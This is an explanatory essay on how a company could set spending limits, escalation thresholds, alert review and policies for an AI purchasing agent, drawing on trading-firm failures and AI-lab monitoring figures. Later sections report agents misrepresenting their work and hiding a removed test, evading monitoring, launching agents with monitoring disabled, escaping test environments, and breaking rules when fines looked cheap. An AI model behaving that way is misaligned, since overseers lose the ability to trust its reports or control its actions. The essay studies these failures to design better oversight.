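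One of Knight's trading groups already had a system that automatically shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a limit, but the firm had no similar control on the router or on its total exposure.

A manufacturer could not lose money this quickly, since suppliers take time to deliver and may let it cancel orders. Knight's router also had no discretion, unlike an AI agent. The comparison is still useful because the weakness was in the controls around the software, and a company could install an AI agent with the same weak controls. If a fault made the purchasing agent order ten times too much, every order could still be under $10,000.

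### Totals that stop the system

Knight's arrangements broke the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which was already in force. The SEC had adopted it in 2010 for brokers that connect directly to exchanges. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

Rule 15c3-5 requires two kinds of financial control. First, a broker must set limits in advance on its total exposure and on each customer's, and block orders that would exceed them. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) adds narrower limits where appropriate, for example by industry or security. Second, the broker must block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others, checking orders both individually and over short periods.

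The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains how its staff read these requirements. If any part of a trade is electronic, the pre-trade controls must be automated. A floor broker who takes an order by telephone and trades it by hand may rely on manual checks. Each broker sets its own dollar limits, but must be ready to show why it chose them, how they meaningfully limit losses, and how it keeps them up to date. The chief executive must certify the controls every year.

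Some brokers still fail to set reasonable limits in advance, according to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of compliance findings from the brokerage industry's own regulator. In 2025, FINRA also criticised unreasonable aggregate daily limits. A cap set far above the system's normal activity satisfies a checklist but stops very little.

No such rule covers a manufacturer's purchasing, but some boards set their own limits on totals. Future plc's *Matters Reserved for the Board* (2025), from a British magazine publisher, requires board approval to buy or sell any asset costing more than £250,000, or assets worth more than £1 million in total between board meetings. The limit on the total is four times the limit on a single asset. If the invented company's board copied that ratio for all purchases, it would have to approve any purchases beyond a total of $20 million between meetings, and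 the agent would reach that total in two and a half days. A workable cap would have to be based on the $8 million a day the company expects to spend.

A cap of $10 million a day leaves room for busy days, but over 63 days it would allow $630 million, $126 million more than planned. The company would therefore want a quarterly cap as well, and perhaps one for each supplier. The daily cap should also depend on how quickly the company can detect a fault.

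The software has to count each order against the limit before sending it. Knight's limits for some trading groups ignored outstanding orders. Similarly, if 20 copies of an agent check the budget at the same moment and each finds $9,000 left, they could spend $180,000 in total. The system in *Provable Authority* prevents this by setting the money aside before allowing a payment.

### Limits by amount and limits by kind

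These controls all depend on the amount of money involved. A company can also limit an agent by the kind of decision, whatever the amount. Future plc's board approves every political donation, and Moonpig's board decides on large-scale redundancies and any move into a new type of activity. At the Welsh health board, a committee must approve certain "novel" or "contentious" payments in advance, even small ones.

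Writers on AI agents recommend similar rules. Evans and colleagues suggest that boards set "bright lines" for what agents may never do alone, such as making decisions with serious legal consequences or taking actions that affect vulnerable people. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving agents standing permission for routine tasks that are low-stakes and easy to reverse. For riskier tasks, agents would get access only when they needed it and only until the task was done, with a person's approval where appropriate.

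Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies tell the US government which decisions they will never delegate to agents. Their examples include approving an expensive training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, shutting down agents, and weakening the oversight of agents. Companies would also report any case in which an agent made one of these decisions anyway. To check that staff were not just signing whatever they received, a company would include deliberately flawed proposals among those sent for approval and count how many were rejected. Pistillo and colleagues note that it is unclear which decisions the leading companies have committed to reserve for humans.

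Disclosure would let outsiders compare companies' lists and make it harder for a company to quietly shorten its list when human approval became inconvenient. But a list is only as effective as the controls that enforce it. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the filters companies use to block risky actions stop only what someone has defined as risky, and that some agents have got around restrictions meant to contain them.

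The two approaches catch different mistakes. The table compares three limits that the invented company might set.

| What goes wrong | $10,000 per order | $10 million per day | An engineer must approve safety parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misplaced decimal point turns a $4,000 order into $400,000 | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it, unless it is a safety part |
| A fault makes the agent order ten times too much | Misses it | Stops it after about an hour | Misses most of it |
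| The agent pays 1% too much | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The agent buys a cheaper bolt that is too weak for a brake | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it, if the system recognises the part |

None of the three catches the overpayment, because none compares the price with what the item should have cost. An employee could make that comparison by getting outside quotes for a random sample of orders. With errors of around $100 each, 400 orders would be enough to measure the average overpayment to within about $10.

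The main practical advantage of limiting decisions by amount is that every order already has a price, which software can compare with the limit without interpreting the order. To apply a limit by kind, a person or program must first classify the decision. An experienced official can tell that a payment is contentious because she reads the newspapers and knows who might complain. If the agent does the classifying, the limit depends on the judgement of the agent it is supposed to restrain.

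The list of decisions that need approval can also be too long. If the company's list covered half of all purchases, people would have 2,000 a day to approve and would soon stop reading them. KPMG's *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026) predicts that as agents become more reliable, companies will move from approving actions in advance to supervising them within set limits. That may suit purchases of routine supplies, which the company can often return. It suits irreversible decisions poorly, because a supervisor who notices a mistake afterwards can only limit the damage.

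### Harms without a price

Dollar limits are weakest where the harm has little to do with the price. A bolt that costs $3 can make a brake fail. The agent might email confidential drawings to 40 suppliers to get better quotes, which costs nothing, or buy $900 worth of fabric from a factory that uses forced labour. Even lowering the $10,000 limit to $1,000 would catch none of these.

The company could rely on a human buyer with the same limit to know not to send out the drawings, but it has to give an agent explicit rules for some of that common knowledge.

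Limits can also apply to things other than money. *Bounded Agents* proposes several limits for an agent's session, which the surrounding software tracks and the agent cannot change. They include a maximum number of irreversible effects, a maximum level of data sensitivity, and a cap on the "cumulative blast radius", which is roughly the total damage the agent's actions could do. At the invented company, the agent might be limited to five orders a day that cannot be cancelled, and might need a person's approval before sending confidential drawings to anyone.

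Counts like these can catch gradual changes that a list of forbidden decisions would miss. Suppose the agent moves one part after another to the cheapest supplier. Each change is sensible and saves a few hundred dollars, but after a year a single factory makes 60% of the company's components, although no single order was a decision to depend on it. A fire there would halt production. If the company capped any one supplier's share of its parts, the agent would have to ask a manager before relying that heavily on one factory.

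Someone still has to decide what to count and how to score it. Cancelled orders and suppliers' shares are fairly easy to measure, but damage to the company's reputation is not, and two reasonable managers could rate the same order very differently. Engineers can mark safety-critical physical parts in the catalogue beforehand, so that the ordering software applies the rule without input from the agent. The cautious choice for a part that nobody has classified is to treat it like a blank row in the matrix, with a limit of zero until a person reviews it, though with a large catalogue that could mean a long queue in the first few months.

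## Thresholds for passing a decision upwards

Queuing a part for classification is the first step in a longer escalation process. When an agent is not allowed to decide something, or probably should not, the decision has to go to someone who can make it, occasionally the directors. A human buyer could start this process by walking over to a supervisor's desk, but for an AI agent the company has to build that first step and pay people to answer.

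### One matter on its way up

Suppose fraudsters set up a fake supplier that delivers worthless machine parts, and the example company's purchasing agent starts buying from it. The agent places 20 orders a day at $9,000 each. No order exceeds the $10,000 limit, but the company loses $180,000 a day. Company policy requires any suspected fraud above $1 million to go to the board, and the losses pass that amount on the sixth working day.

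The company first needs a trigger, a rule or program that picks the matter out from its other purchases. It might flag any new supplier whose orders pass $100,000 in a day, which would catch this one on the first afternoon. Fraudsters who knew the rule could avoid it by splitting the orders among four false suppliers.

A trigger can also stop working without anyone noticing, as happened at the London trading arm of the US bank Citigroup in May 2021. According to a *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, a British financial regulator, the bank's software began turning a client's order for one company's shares into about 600 orders a second. Months earlier, staff had asked engineers to switch off some redundant checks, and a bug had also disabled the check for duplicate orders. The disabled check sent no alerts, so the bank's monitoring staff saw nothing wrong. The exchange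 spotted the problem, and by the time the bank cancelled the order, its software had generated more than a million smaller ones.

If the trigger works, a purchasing clerk opens the alert, along with 25 others that day, and finds convincing paperwork prepared by the fraudsters. If she approves the supplier, nobody more senior sees the case, and the software may stop flagging the supplier. The company's records then show that a person checked, which leaves it worse off than if nobody had looked.

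If she is suspicious, she tells the head of operations. He promised the savings that justified buying the agent, so a fraud that the agent missed would embarrass him. He may also have a good reason to wait, since he does not want to alarm the chief executive over a misunderstanding. A week of discreet enquiries costs the company another $900,000. He might then block the supplier and close the matter before anyone has asked why the agent accepted it or whether there are other suppliers like it.

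Suppose instead that he tells the chief executive, who calls the chair of the audit committee. The chair hears about the fraud from people who have already decided what kind of problem it is. She can question them, call a committee meeting or alert the other directors, but she usually cannot switch off the agent herself. If a different committee oversees AI, each chair may assume the other is dealing with the fraud.

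The full board can meet within days if someone asks it to. Waiting for the next regular meeting would take about 17 working days at an average large company, and the agent would spend another $3 million on worthless parts in that time.

Even a fairly reliable chain loses many cases. If the trigger, the clerk, the executives and the committee chair each forward nine out of ten of the matters that deserve it, and their failures are unrelated, about a third of those matters never reach the board. Each extra level of review increases that share. A company can shorten the chain for certain events, for example by letting the clerk report any suspected fraud directly to internal audit, which then calls the committee chair. The drawback is that the chair will also hear about some misunderstandings.

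### Relying on the agent to report its own doubt

The easiest trigger to set up is an instruction telling the agent to ask a person whenever it is unsure, as employees do when they query an odd invoice. This would probably catch some useful cases, such as two suppliers with nearly identical names. It would not catch the false supplier if the fraud was convincing, because the agent would not be unsure.

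An agent can also have the right doubt but resolve it without asking anyone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which its models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes the company's account of one case. The model recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that they were not. A person in the same position could have stopped to ask the testers.

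An agent's report is sometimes false. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the work of Transluce, the AI research organisation that published the study. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in a similar share. Some claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work when it had not. In one session, the agent recorded in its working notes that it had removed a failing test, but listed the tests as successfully converted in its summary for the user. A trigger based only on the summary would have missed the removal, but one that also used the notes might have caught it.

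Although 2% is a small share, false reports do the most damage in an escalation system when they are about the sessions that went wrong. An agent that reported honestly on every good purchase but described the bad ones as good would be useless for triggering escalation.

Someone also has to notice when an agent raises a problem. According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic disclosed that some of its agents had refused to do parts of an assigned task, and that the staff running them did not notice until a manual review three days later. Refusing is about as clear an objection as an agent can make. People ignore warnings from conventional software too. Knight Capital's staff ignored automatic emails about its faulty server that arrived before the market opened.

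An agent's doubts are worth collecting, but the company also needs triggers that do not depend on them, such as rules in the ordering software or a separate AI system that reads each order. The agent should not have permission to change those triggers. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched other agents with monitoring disabled.

### How many alerts people can review

Suppose the invented company installs a detector that checks all 4,000 of its daily purchases, of which 20 (0.5%) are bad. The detector catches 90% of the bad purchases and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

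- It flags 18 of the 20 bad purchases and misses two.
- It also flags about 80 of the 3,980 good ones.
- People therefore receive about 98 alerts a day, of which 18% are real.

If each alert takes about 18 minutes to investigate, one person can review 26 in an eight-hour day, so the company needs four reviewers. That is a much better use of people than having eight clerks glance at every purchase for a minute each. Four reviewers can handle 104 alerts a day, but chance alone would push the number above that on about one day in four, and the extra alerts would wait until the next morning.

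The 98 alerts include so many false alarms because good purchases outnumber bad ones by 199 to one, so even a small error rate on the good ones produces many mistakes. The effect gets stronger as the agent improves and bad purchases become rarer. The table uses the same detector throughout and varies only the share of bad purchases.

| Share of purchases that are bad | Alerts a day | Real problems among them | Share of alerts that are real |
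|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 256 | 180 | 70% |
| 0.5% | 98 | 18 | 18% |
| 0.05% | 82 | about 2 | 2% |

If the agent became ten times more reliable, the company would still need four reviewers, but each would see a real problem only about once every two days. The reviewers would struggle to stay attentive, and a manager would find it hard to justify their salaries, even though the few remaining bad purchases could be large.

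If the company grew to 40,000 purchases a day, it would need 38 reviewers. It could instead keep four and make the detector less sensitive, which resembles responding to breaches of a limit by raising the limit. The number of additional bad purchases it would miss depends on how well the detector separates good purchases from bad ones. Suppose the detector gives each purchase a suspicion score, and the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. If it catches 90% of bad purchases and flags 2% of good ones, the centres of the curves are about 3.3 standard deviations apart. To reduce alerts to 104 a day, the company would have to raise the threshold until the detector caught only 46% of bad purchases. It would then miss 108 a day, compared with 20 if it hired the extra reviewers.

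The one advantage of the higher threshold is that almost nine in ten alerts would be real. Reviewers would probably find the system much improved, as would a manager who judged it by its false alarms. But counting alerts would not reveal the 108 missed purchases.

All these figures are calculated as if bad purchases were independent, each with a 90% chance of detection. If they share a cause, the detector may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. The false supplier's 20 orders a day look much alike, so a detector that misses the first will probably miss the other 19.

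When reviewers cannot get to every alert promptly, they need to see the most important ones first. In May 2018, a client wanted to move a holding of 3.5 million shares to Citigroup, whose London traders had to buy and sell the same number of shares at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff saw the rejected purchase in time to resend part of it. They did not see the rejected sale until the closing auction was over, because their screen did not rank alerts by size or link related orders. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

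### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Four years later, the same trading business had a much larger accident. Several people received warnings, but almost none of them acted. The Prudential Regulation Authority reconstructed the accident minute by minute.

On a public holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index, each worth more than $7,600. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units and created a basket of 349 different shares worth $444 billion.

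The trader checked the size before pressing the button, but the field they looked at relied on a price feed that was not working, and the software had substituted a price of −1. The field showed minus 58 million, close enough to the expected figure, although other fields on the screen showed the true total.

A pop-up window then showed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which stop an order outright. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader overrode without having to read them all. The most useful warning should have been a soft block on any basket above $100 million. It was at the bottom of the list, and because the price feed was down, it showed only a message that the software could not work out the basket's value.

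The hard blocks applied to individual shares, and some had very high limits, including one of $2 billion. They stopped more than half of the basket. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's other main financial regulator, puts the amount that reached the trading algorithm at $189 billion, while the Prudential Regulation Authority puts it at $196 billion. No hard block applied to the total value of a basket, although the bank's equivalent desk in New York had used one for about nine years.

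Within six seconds, the algorithm issued 284 alerts, each for an order above $25 million. The team that normally watched for these was on holiday, and the person covering from another desk did not pass them on. The desk's staff noticed that European share prices were moving sharply and searched the newswires for an explanation, without realising that their own firm was selling.

A separate risk team should have received alerts about orders that the algorithm had suspended, but its system filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts, which covered most of the money involved. The team emailed the covering desk at 9.31, more than 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

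The trader discovered the mistake while checking whether a junior colleague had booked a different trade correctly. The risk screen showed a negative position that had already reached $800 million and was growing rapidly, when it should have shown a holding of about $1.1 billion. The trader cancelled the order about 15 minutes after entering it, by which time the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares. The two regulators later fined the firm a total of about £62 million.

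Automatic controls stopped most of the orders that morning. Besides the hard blocks, the algorithm's own checks suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion. The staff responsible for responding to alerts stopped none. The comparison may be a little unfair to them, since the accident lasted only 15 minutes and happened on a holiday, but a company that relies on escalation has to expect some problems to occur on holidays.

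The bank had earlier evidence that traders were ignoring warnings. In 2020, its internal auditors found that managers in the neighbouring ordinary share-trading business were not monitoring how often traders overrode soft blocks, including in the order system involved in the 2022 incident. People reasonably learn to dismiss a warning that is usually wrong. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader who had closed a pop-up explained that traders often received it because of problems with prices and market data.

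A human made the original mistake at Citigroup. An AI agent could read all 711 warnings in seconds and might well notice that the basket was far too large, but it could override them just as quickly if its instructions emphasised completing the sale. A soft block is useful only if the person who receives it has some reason to reconsider, such as a bonus or a job to lose. At the invented company, it would be safer to make every block hard for the agent, so that only a person could override it. The company should then count the overrides, which would cost it almost nothing and would show when people had stopped reading the warnings.

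### What happens while a matter waits

Every escalation system needs a rule for what happens until someone responds. If the agent asks for permission to place an order, the order normally waits. If a detector flags orders the agent is allowed to place without permission, the agent usually keeps placing them, so any damage grows with each hour of delay.

Anthropic reversed that default for some of its tests after the break-ins. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for a model aggressively probing or trying to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly getting access to the internet. The program blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. That person then decides whether to restart the work, so a slow answer delays the work but does not let the model continue.

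OpenAI relies more on its staff. Pistillo and colleagues infer from the company's incident report that employees who receive a notification should either quickly dismiss it as a false alarm or pause the agent within 30 minutes. They also warn about controls that block only a single action, because the agent can keep looking for another way to do the same thing. Stopping more of the agent's work would prevent this, but the work would take longer.

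When an alert came in, the invented company could hold the flagged order and freeze new orders to that supplier until someone had reviewed the case. It could not halt all purchasing for every alert, because it gets 98 a day and about 80 are false. If the clerk had frozen orders to the fake supplier on the second morning, the loss would have stayed near $180,000 however long the head of operations took to investigate. But about 80 good orders a day would have to wait for a review, and some might be for parts that a production line needed that afternoon.

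Companies therefore need separate limits for stopping purchases and for making them. The clerk may commit the company to only $10,000, but she should be able to suspend an agent that spends $8 million a day, because the people nearest the alerts can act fastest. Her managers can restart it. If the matrix gave each rank the same authority to stop purchases as to make them, she would have to find the chief executive before she could halt a $2 million fault.

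### Who reads the alerts at AI laboratories

The AI laboratories Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how many alerts about their own agents reach a person. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, each the record of one piece of work by an agent. AI systems filter and summarise these, and people read about 50.

Pistillo and colleagues took these numbers from two Anthropic publications. The flag rate, one or two in every thousand transcripts, comes from measurements published in September 2026, and the count of human reviews comes from the *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Together, the two figures imply that people read between one transcript in a million and one in two million. They cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

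OpenAI disclosed its numbers in March 2026. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's system monitored tens of millions of records of agents writing software over five months. About 1,000 produced alerts of moderate severity, which went to the company's safety and security teams, and many of these came from employees deliberately testing the system. No real conversation produced an alert of the highest severity. The moderate alerts averaged about 46 a week, close to Anthropic's 50, although the two companies count different things.

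If the invented company's staff reviewed purchases as rarely as Anthropic's staff review transcripts, they would review one purchase every year or two. The comparison is exaggerated, because most transcripts are routine programming and many involve no commitment to anyone outside the company. Anthropic also probably couldn't do much else with people alone. At 26 reviews per person per day, reading every flagged transcript would take about 770 full-time reviewers, more than a fifth of its workforce.

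These figures cover only review by employees, which is the first two steps of the ladder. None of them includes a case that went to a director.

Companies need to know how many serious cases the automatic filters discard before anyone reads them, but the evidence is only indirect. OpenAI found that its monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported separately, as well as some they had not reported. That is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, and the monitor could miss the same subtle cases.

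The break-ins during Anthropic's tests are less encouraging. According to Casar's office, the company began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic's first search, which relied on an AI agent, covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from tests that later turned out to have had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth incident, dating from January.

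Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million (1.9%) with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, and no others as serious. The 1.9% is almost the same as the false-alarm rate in the purchasing example, but here there were only four real cases among the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. One person reading 26 a day would have needed about 1,400 years to review them, so an AI reviewer was the only realistic choice. The conclusion that there was no fifth incident depends on how well that reviewer works.

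Human review would also be slow in an emergency. Anthropic's reviews almost always happen within a week, and sooner when a model is new. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags when people can read only 50 a week, which would take nearly two years to clear. They accept that reviewers could work faster in a crisis, but doubt that reviewers could keep up with a severe one. They expect long queues to push companies towards letting AI systems shut down other agents on their own. Delegating that decision may be sensible when people can easily reverse the shutdown.

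### Whether the reviewer really decides

The calculations so far are based on reviewers recognising every bad purchase the detector sends them. If the four reviewers recognise only 80% of these, they and the detector together catch about 14 of the 20 bad purchases each day. Roughly 350 bad purchases a quarter would get through, including more than 200 that a reviewer had approved.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole and cited by Pistillo and colleagues, distinguishes the right to decide from effective control over the decision. A manager who has the right but lacks the information tends to approve what a better-informed subordinate proposes. Similarly, the reviewer of an AI agent's purchase often knows only what the agent has written about it.

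Recent experimental evidence is thin. In a trial published by Anthropic, experts making judgement calls about research chose the option that their AI agent secretly favoured 86% of the time. The result is worrying because experts might be expected to resist a bad recommendation better than most people. But the trial measured how far an agent can steer a choice, often between options that reasonable people could disagree about. A reviewer looking for a false invoice has a right answer to find, which may make the task easier, but has to keep finding it, which probably makes it harder. Psychologists have long known that people miss rare things more often than common ones when searching for them.

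Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how well human reviewers at the AI laboratories catch problems in the cases that AI monitors pass to them. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step or the AI summaries that come before it, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. The monitors have had more scrutiny. Apollo Research inserted failures of varying severity into real records of agents' work and measured how many the two companies' monitors missed.

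### Planting errors to test reviewers

Some other industries already use planted cases to test their staff, as Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to do. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray displays and records how often they notice them. US medical laboratories must test samples whose correct results they do not know, alongside real patients' samples, and can face sanctions if they get them wrong.

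The invented company could add two false purchases a day to the reviewers' queue, with the ordering software set to cancel them whatever the reviewers decided. This would provide 126 tests a quarter and add 2% to the reviewers' work. If the reviewers rejected 80% of the false purchases, the company would know their true rejection rate to within about seven percentage points. It would also need to count how many good purchases they rejected, since a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score on these tests.

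What the test measures depends on where the company plants the errors. A false purchase placed directly in the review queue tests only the reviewers. If it is placed among the agent's other orders, the detector has to flag it before the reviewers see it, so this tests the whole system. With a detector that catches 90% and reviewers who catch 80%, about 28% of the false purchases placed this way would go through. The company would need both tests to know whether to improve the detector or hire more reviewers.

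People who suspect a test pay closer attention, as Pistillo and colleagues note, so results on planted errors probably overstate everyday performance. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases, especially if the same manager writes them all. The tests can include only mistakes that someone has thought of. A company that had never imagined a supplier manipulating its agent with the words "limited availability" would not test for this, and could score well while missing every real case of it.

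The upper steps of the ladder are harder to test, because few matters get that far and executives' time is expensive, but the company could run an exercise once or twice a year. With the agreement of the audit committee's chair, internal audit could plant evidence of a $1.2 million supplier fraud on a Tuesday and record when each person heard about it and what they did. If nobody had told the chair by Friday, she would know that the $1 million threshold was not working and could ask who had failed to pass the matter on.

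## Policies approved in advance

Even with the detector installed, about 3,900 of the purchasing agent's 4,000 daily purchases go through without a person looking at them, because they never reach a limit or trigger an alert. The board influences those purchases mainly through the policies it approved in advance. The treasurer's policy on government bonds was easy to write, because anyone can check what a bond is and when it matures. A policy on how the company should behave is harder to write. Directors usually state it in a sentence or two, and other people turn that into rules.

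### From risk appetite to working rules

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that works on the supervision of large financial institutions, explains how a board's risk policy should become operating limits in its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). A financial institution's board should first approve a risk appetite statement, which describes the amount and kinds of risk the institution will accept or avoid. Limits then divide the total amount of risk between business lines, subsidiaries and types of risk. The chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer turn the board's expectations into targets and constraints that each business line has to follow.

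The FSB wrote these principles for institutions whose failure could damage the whole financial system, though it considers them relevant to smaller financial firms too. Manufacturers don't have to use them, but their boards have the same job.

Limits on monetary losses are easy to divide among parts of a company. A bank that will accept losses of up to $100 million in a bad year can allot $60 million to one division and $40 million to another, then add up the results. The FSB also wants the statement to cover risks that are harder to count, such as harm to the firm's reputation and unethical practices. It asks firms to address these in words, with some boundary or indicator that lets the board monitor them. But it also says limits should not be "overly complicated, ambiguous, or subjective". A sentence about fairness is ambiguous and subjective, so turning it into a limit removes much of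 its meaning.

Suppose the invented company's board adopts the sentence "we treat suppliers fairly". It might reach the purchasing agent like this.

| Level | Wording | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Board's statement | We treat suppliers fairly | |
| Risk appetite | We pay on time and do not use our size to force unreasonable terms on suppliers | Kinds of unfairness that nobody listed, such as misleading a supplier |
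| Limits | Pay 95% of invoices within 30 days, with no more than ten justified complaints a quarter | Anything suppliers don't complain about |
| Purchasing rules | Get three quotes for orders above $5,000, and pay a supplier's costs if we cancel | The reason for each rule |
| Agent's instructions | Keep the plant supplied at the lowest total cost, following the purchasing rules | How much extra the company would pay to be fair |

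Each step makes the policy easier to check but also narrower. The company could meet the 95% limit while always paying its smallest suppliers late, which might mean late payment on 200 invoices a day from the firms least able to wait. A supplier that depends on the company for half its sales is unlikely to complain. An agent that has already chosen a supplier could also ask two others for quotes just to satisfy the purchasing rule, which would waste their time and be a little unfair to them.

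If a small supplier means to quote $900 for a part but types $90, nothing in the bottom three rows stops the agent from accepting. The directors would probably think it unfair to exploit an obvious typing mistake, and their original sentence covered the case.

One easy remedy is to give the agent the board's sentence along with the rules. Older purchasing software could not have used it, but a language model might well flag the $90 quote. The model would then have to decide how much money fairness is worth, which the directors never specified.

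The FSB recommends comparing the board's view of risk with the view lower down in the company, for example through employee surveys and independent reviews. For an AI agent, the company could write 20 awkward cases like the $90 quote, put them to the directors and the agent, and compare the answers. The directors might disagree on several, and they would benefit from learning this before the agent has to choose.

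### Rules in code and rules in words

A company can build a rule into its ordering software, which then refuses any order that breaks it, or write the rule in the AI agent's instructions and leave the agent to apply it. A $10,000 limit on orders works best in the software, which will refuse a larger order even if the agent forgets the limit or decides that it doesn't apply. A rule that requires fairness has to go in the agent's instructions because no program can calculate fairness.

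Software can partly enforce many rules. The ordering software can check that there are three quotes, but not whether the agent asked for them in good faith. It can also pay every invoice on the thirtieth day without involving the agent, which is safer than telling the agent to pay promptly.

*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), which is about assistants that book tables and pay deposits, points out that whether an agent acts or asks depends on more than the model. It also depends on how people instruct the agent, which tools they give it, how much it has learned about the user, and whether an automatic check can stop an action first. An agent can do too little by asking about every step or holding back after the user has clearly told it to proceed. If the invented company's instructions were "be fair, and ask if in doubt", the agent might send its managers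 hundreds of questions a day.

Code has the opposite problem of allowing no sensible exceptions. If only two firms make a particular bearing, a rule requiring three quotes blocks the order and eventually stops the production line. Companies therefore tend to add an emergency override, with a written policy on when to use it. If the agent can use the override itself, the rule is again only an instruction, even though the software appears to enforce it.

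### Why no policy covers every case

Company owners have always left managers some discretion because they could not foresee every decision. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) gives the example of a manager who has to buy raw materials at a fixed price and so misses a saving when the market falls. The owners could tell her to buy at the lowest price instead, but the cheapest supplier might deliver poor material, or there might be rumours about its relations with its workers or regulators. Each correction to the rule leaves other cases uncovered.

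The number of possible cases also grows quickly with the number of relevant facts. If 20 yes-or-no facts could matter to a purchase, such as whether the supplier is new, whether the part is urgent, or whether the price has just changed, they can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or just over a million. The agent's 252,000 purchases in a quarter could cover at most about 24% of them. One rule can deal with many combinations, so the company doesn't need a million rules, but it often cannot tell which combinations need their own rule until a purchase goes wrong.

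Human staff fill these gaps with an understanding they share with their managers and colleagues. A buyer who sees the $90 quote knows roughly what her boss would say about it. She may have met the supplier's owner, and she will have to negotiate with him again next month. The FSB calls this kind of understanding risk culture, and its framework depends on it. The FSB expects a sound risk culture to help people recognise and report new risks, as well as any risk-taking beyond what the board has accepted.

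A language model has some of this understanding too, because it was trained on far more writing about business and good manners than any buyer could read. It can probably explain why accepting the $90 quote would be unfair. However, it has no information about the company's own habits and history unless someone writes them down, and it may correctly identify the right action but still take a different one.

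### Whether longer rulebooks would help

A reasonable objection is that policies may be vague mainly because people cannot remember thousands of detailed rules, whereas machines can. The company could require the agent to confirm any quote more than 50% below the last price paid, unless the item is clearance stock or the supplier has already confirmed the quote, and could write similarly detailed rules for 5,000 other situations. AI systems could also help draft the rules, which would make a long rulebook much cheaper to write.

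Fagan similarly argues that where a company can calculate the right decision, its owners gain less from leaving it to a manager and could have a machine apply detailed rules continuously. But he adds that some changes are impossible to foresee or fully understand in advance, which he thinks is why no corporation today has eliminated managers' discretion.

The objection is largely right for rules written in code. A program can apply 5,000 conditions consistently to every order in a fraction of a second. Its mistakes will come from the people who wrote the conditions.

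Agents are much less reliable when they have to read the rules and apply them. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 65 office tasks at ten fictional companies. Each task came with an expert-written handbook of 20 to 124 pages, and the agent also had the company's files, email and other office software. The requests were routine, such as dealing with the day's unread emails according to the handbook. Programs checked whether the agent had done what the handbook required and avoided what it prohibited.

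The best of 30 model configurations used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and passed every check in 36.2% of trials. Most of the leading models' configurations did so in fewer than 25%. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, so the best score may be higher now.

The agents got most of each task right, but strict grading makes these results look worse than their work was. Each task had about 13 checks, and an agent that got each one right 92.5% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all 13 in only 36% of trials. If the graders allowed one mistake per trial, the same agent would pass about 75%. Panavas and colleagues found a similar jump when they allowed one failure, with the leading agents' scores roughly doubling. Still, a longer rulebook gives an agent more chances to miss a rule, which could be one that prohibits a payment.

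The agents' recurring failures included forgetting details over a long task, following a plausible request from someone who had no authority to make it, and carrying out a required check but then acting against its result. A company could prevent some of these failures by putting the rules into code. Panavas and colleagues mention recent systems that convert written policies into automatic checks on what an agent does. Those systems can handle a rule about who may approve a payment, but a requirement to act "fairly" would have to remain a written policy.

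### When a target pulls the other way

The invented company's agent has a fairness rule and a goal of buying cheaply. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) studied nearly the same conflict in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* They set up 12 language models as a company's purchasing assistant, told them to keep costs down, and asked for toner cartridges. An environmental regulation applied to purchases above $1,000. The cheapest supplier with the relevant certificate charged $5,200, while the cheapest without one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner.

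Ten of the 12 models complied every time when they were told that the regulation required certified suppliers and no fine was mentioned. When the models were told only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, compliance ranged from 19% to 100%. Adding information about fines could reduce compliance. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34% when the explicit requirement came with a small fine and an unlikely audit, apparently because breaking the rule then looked cheaper than following it.

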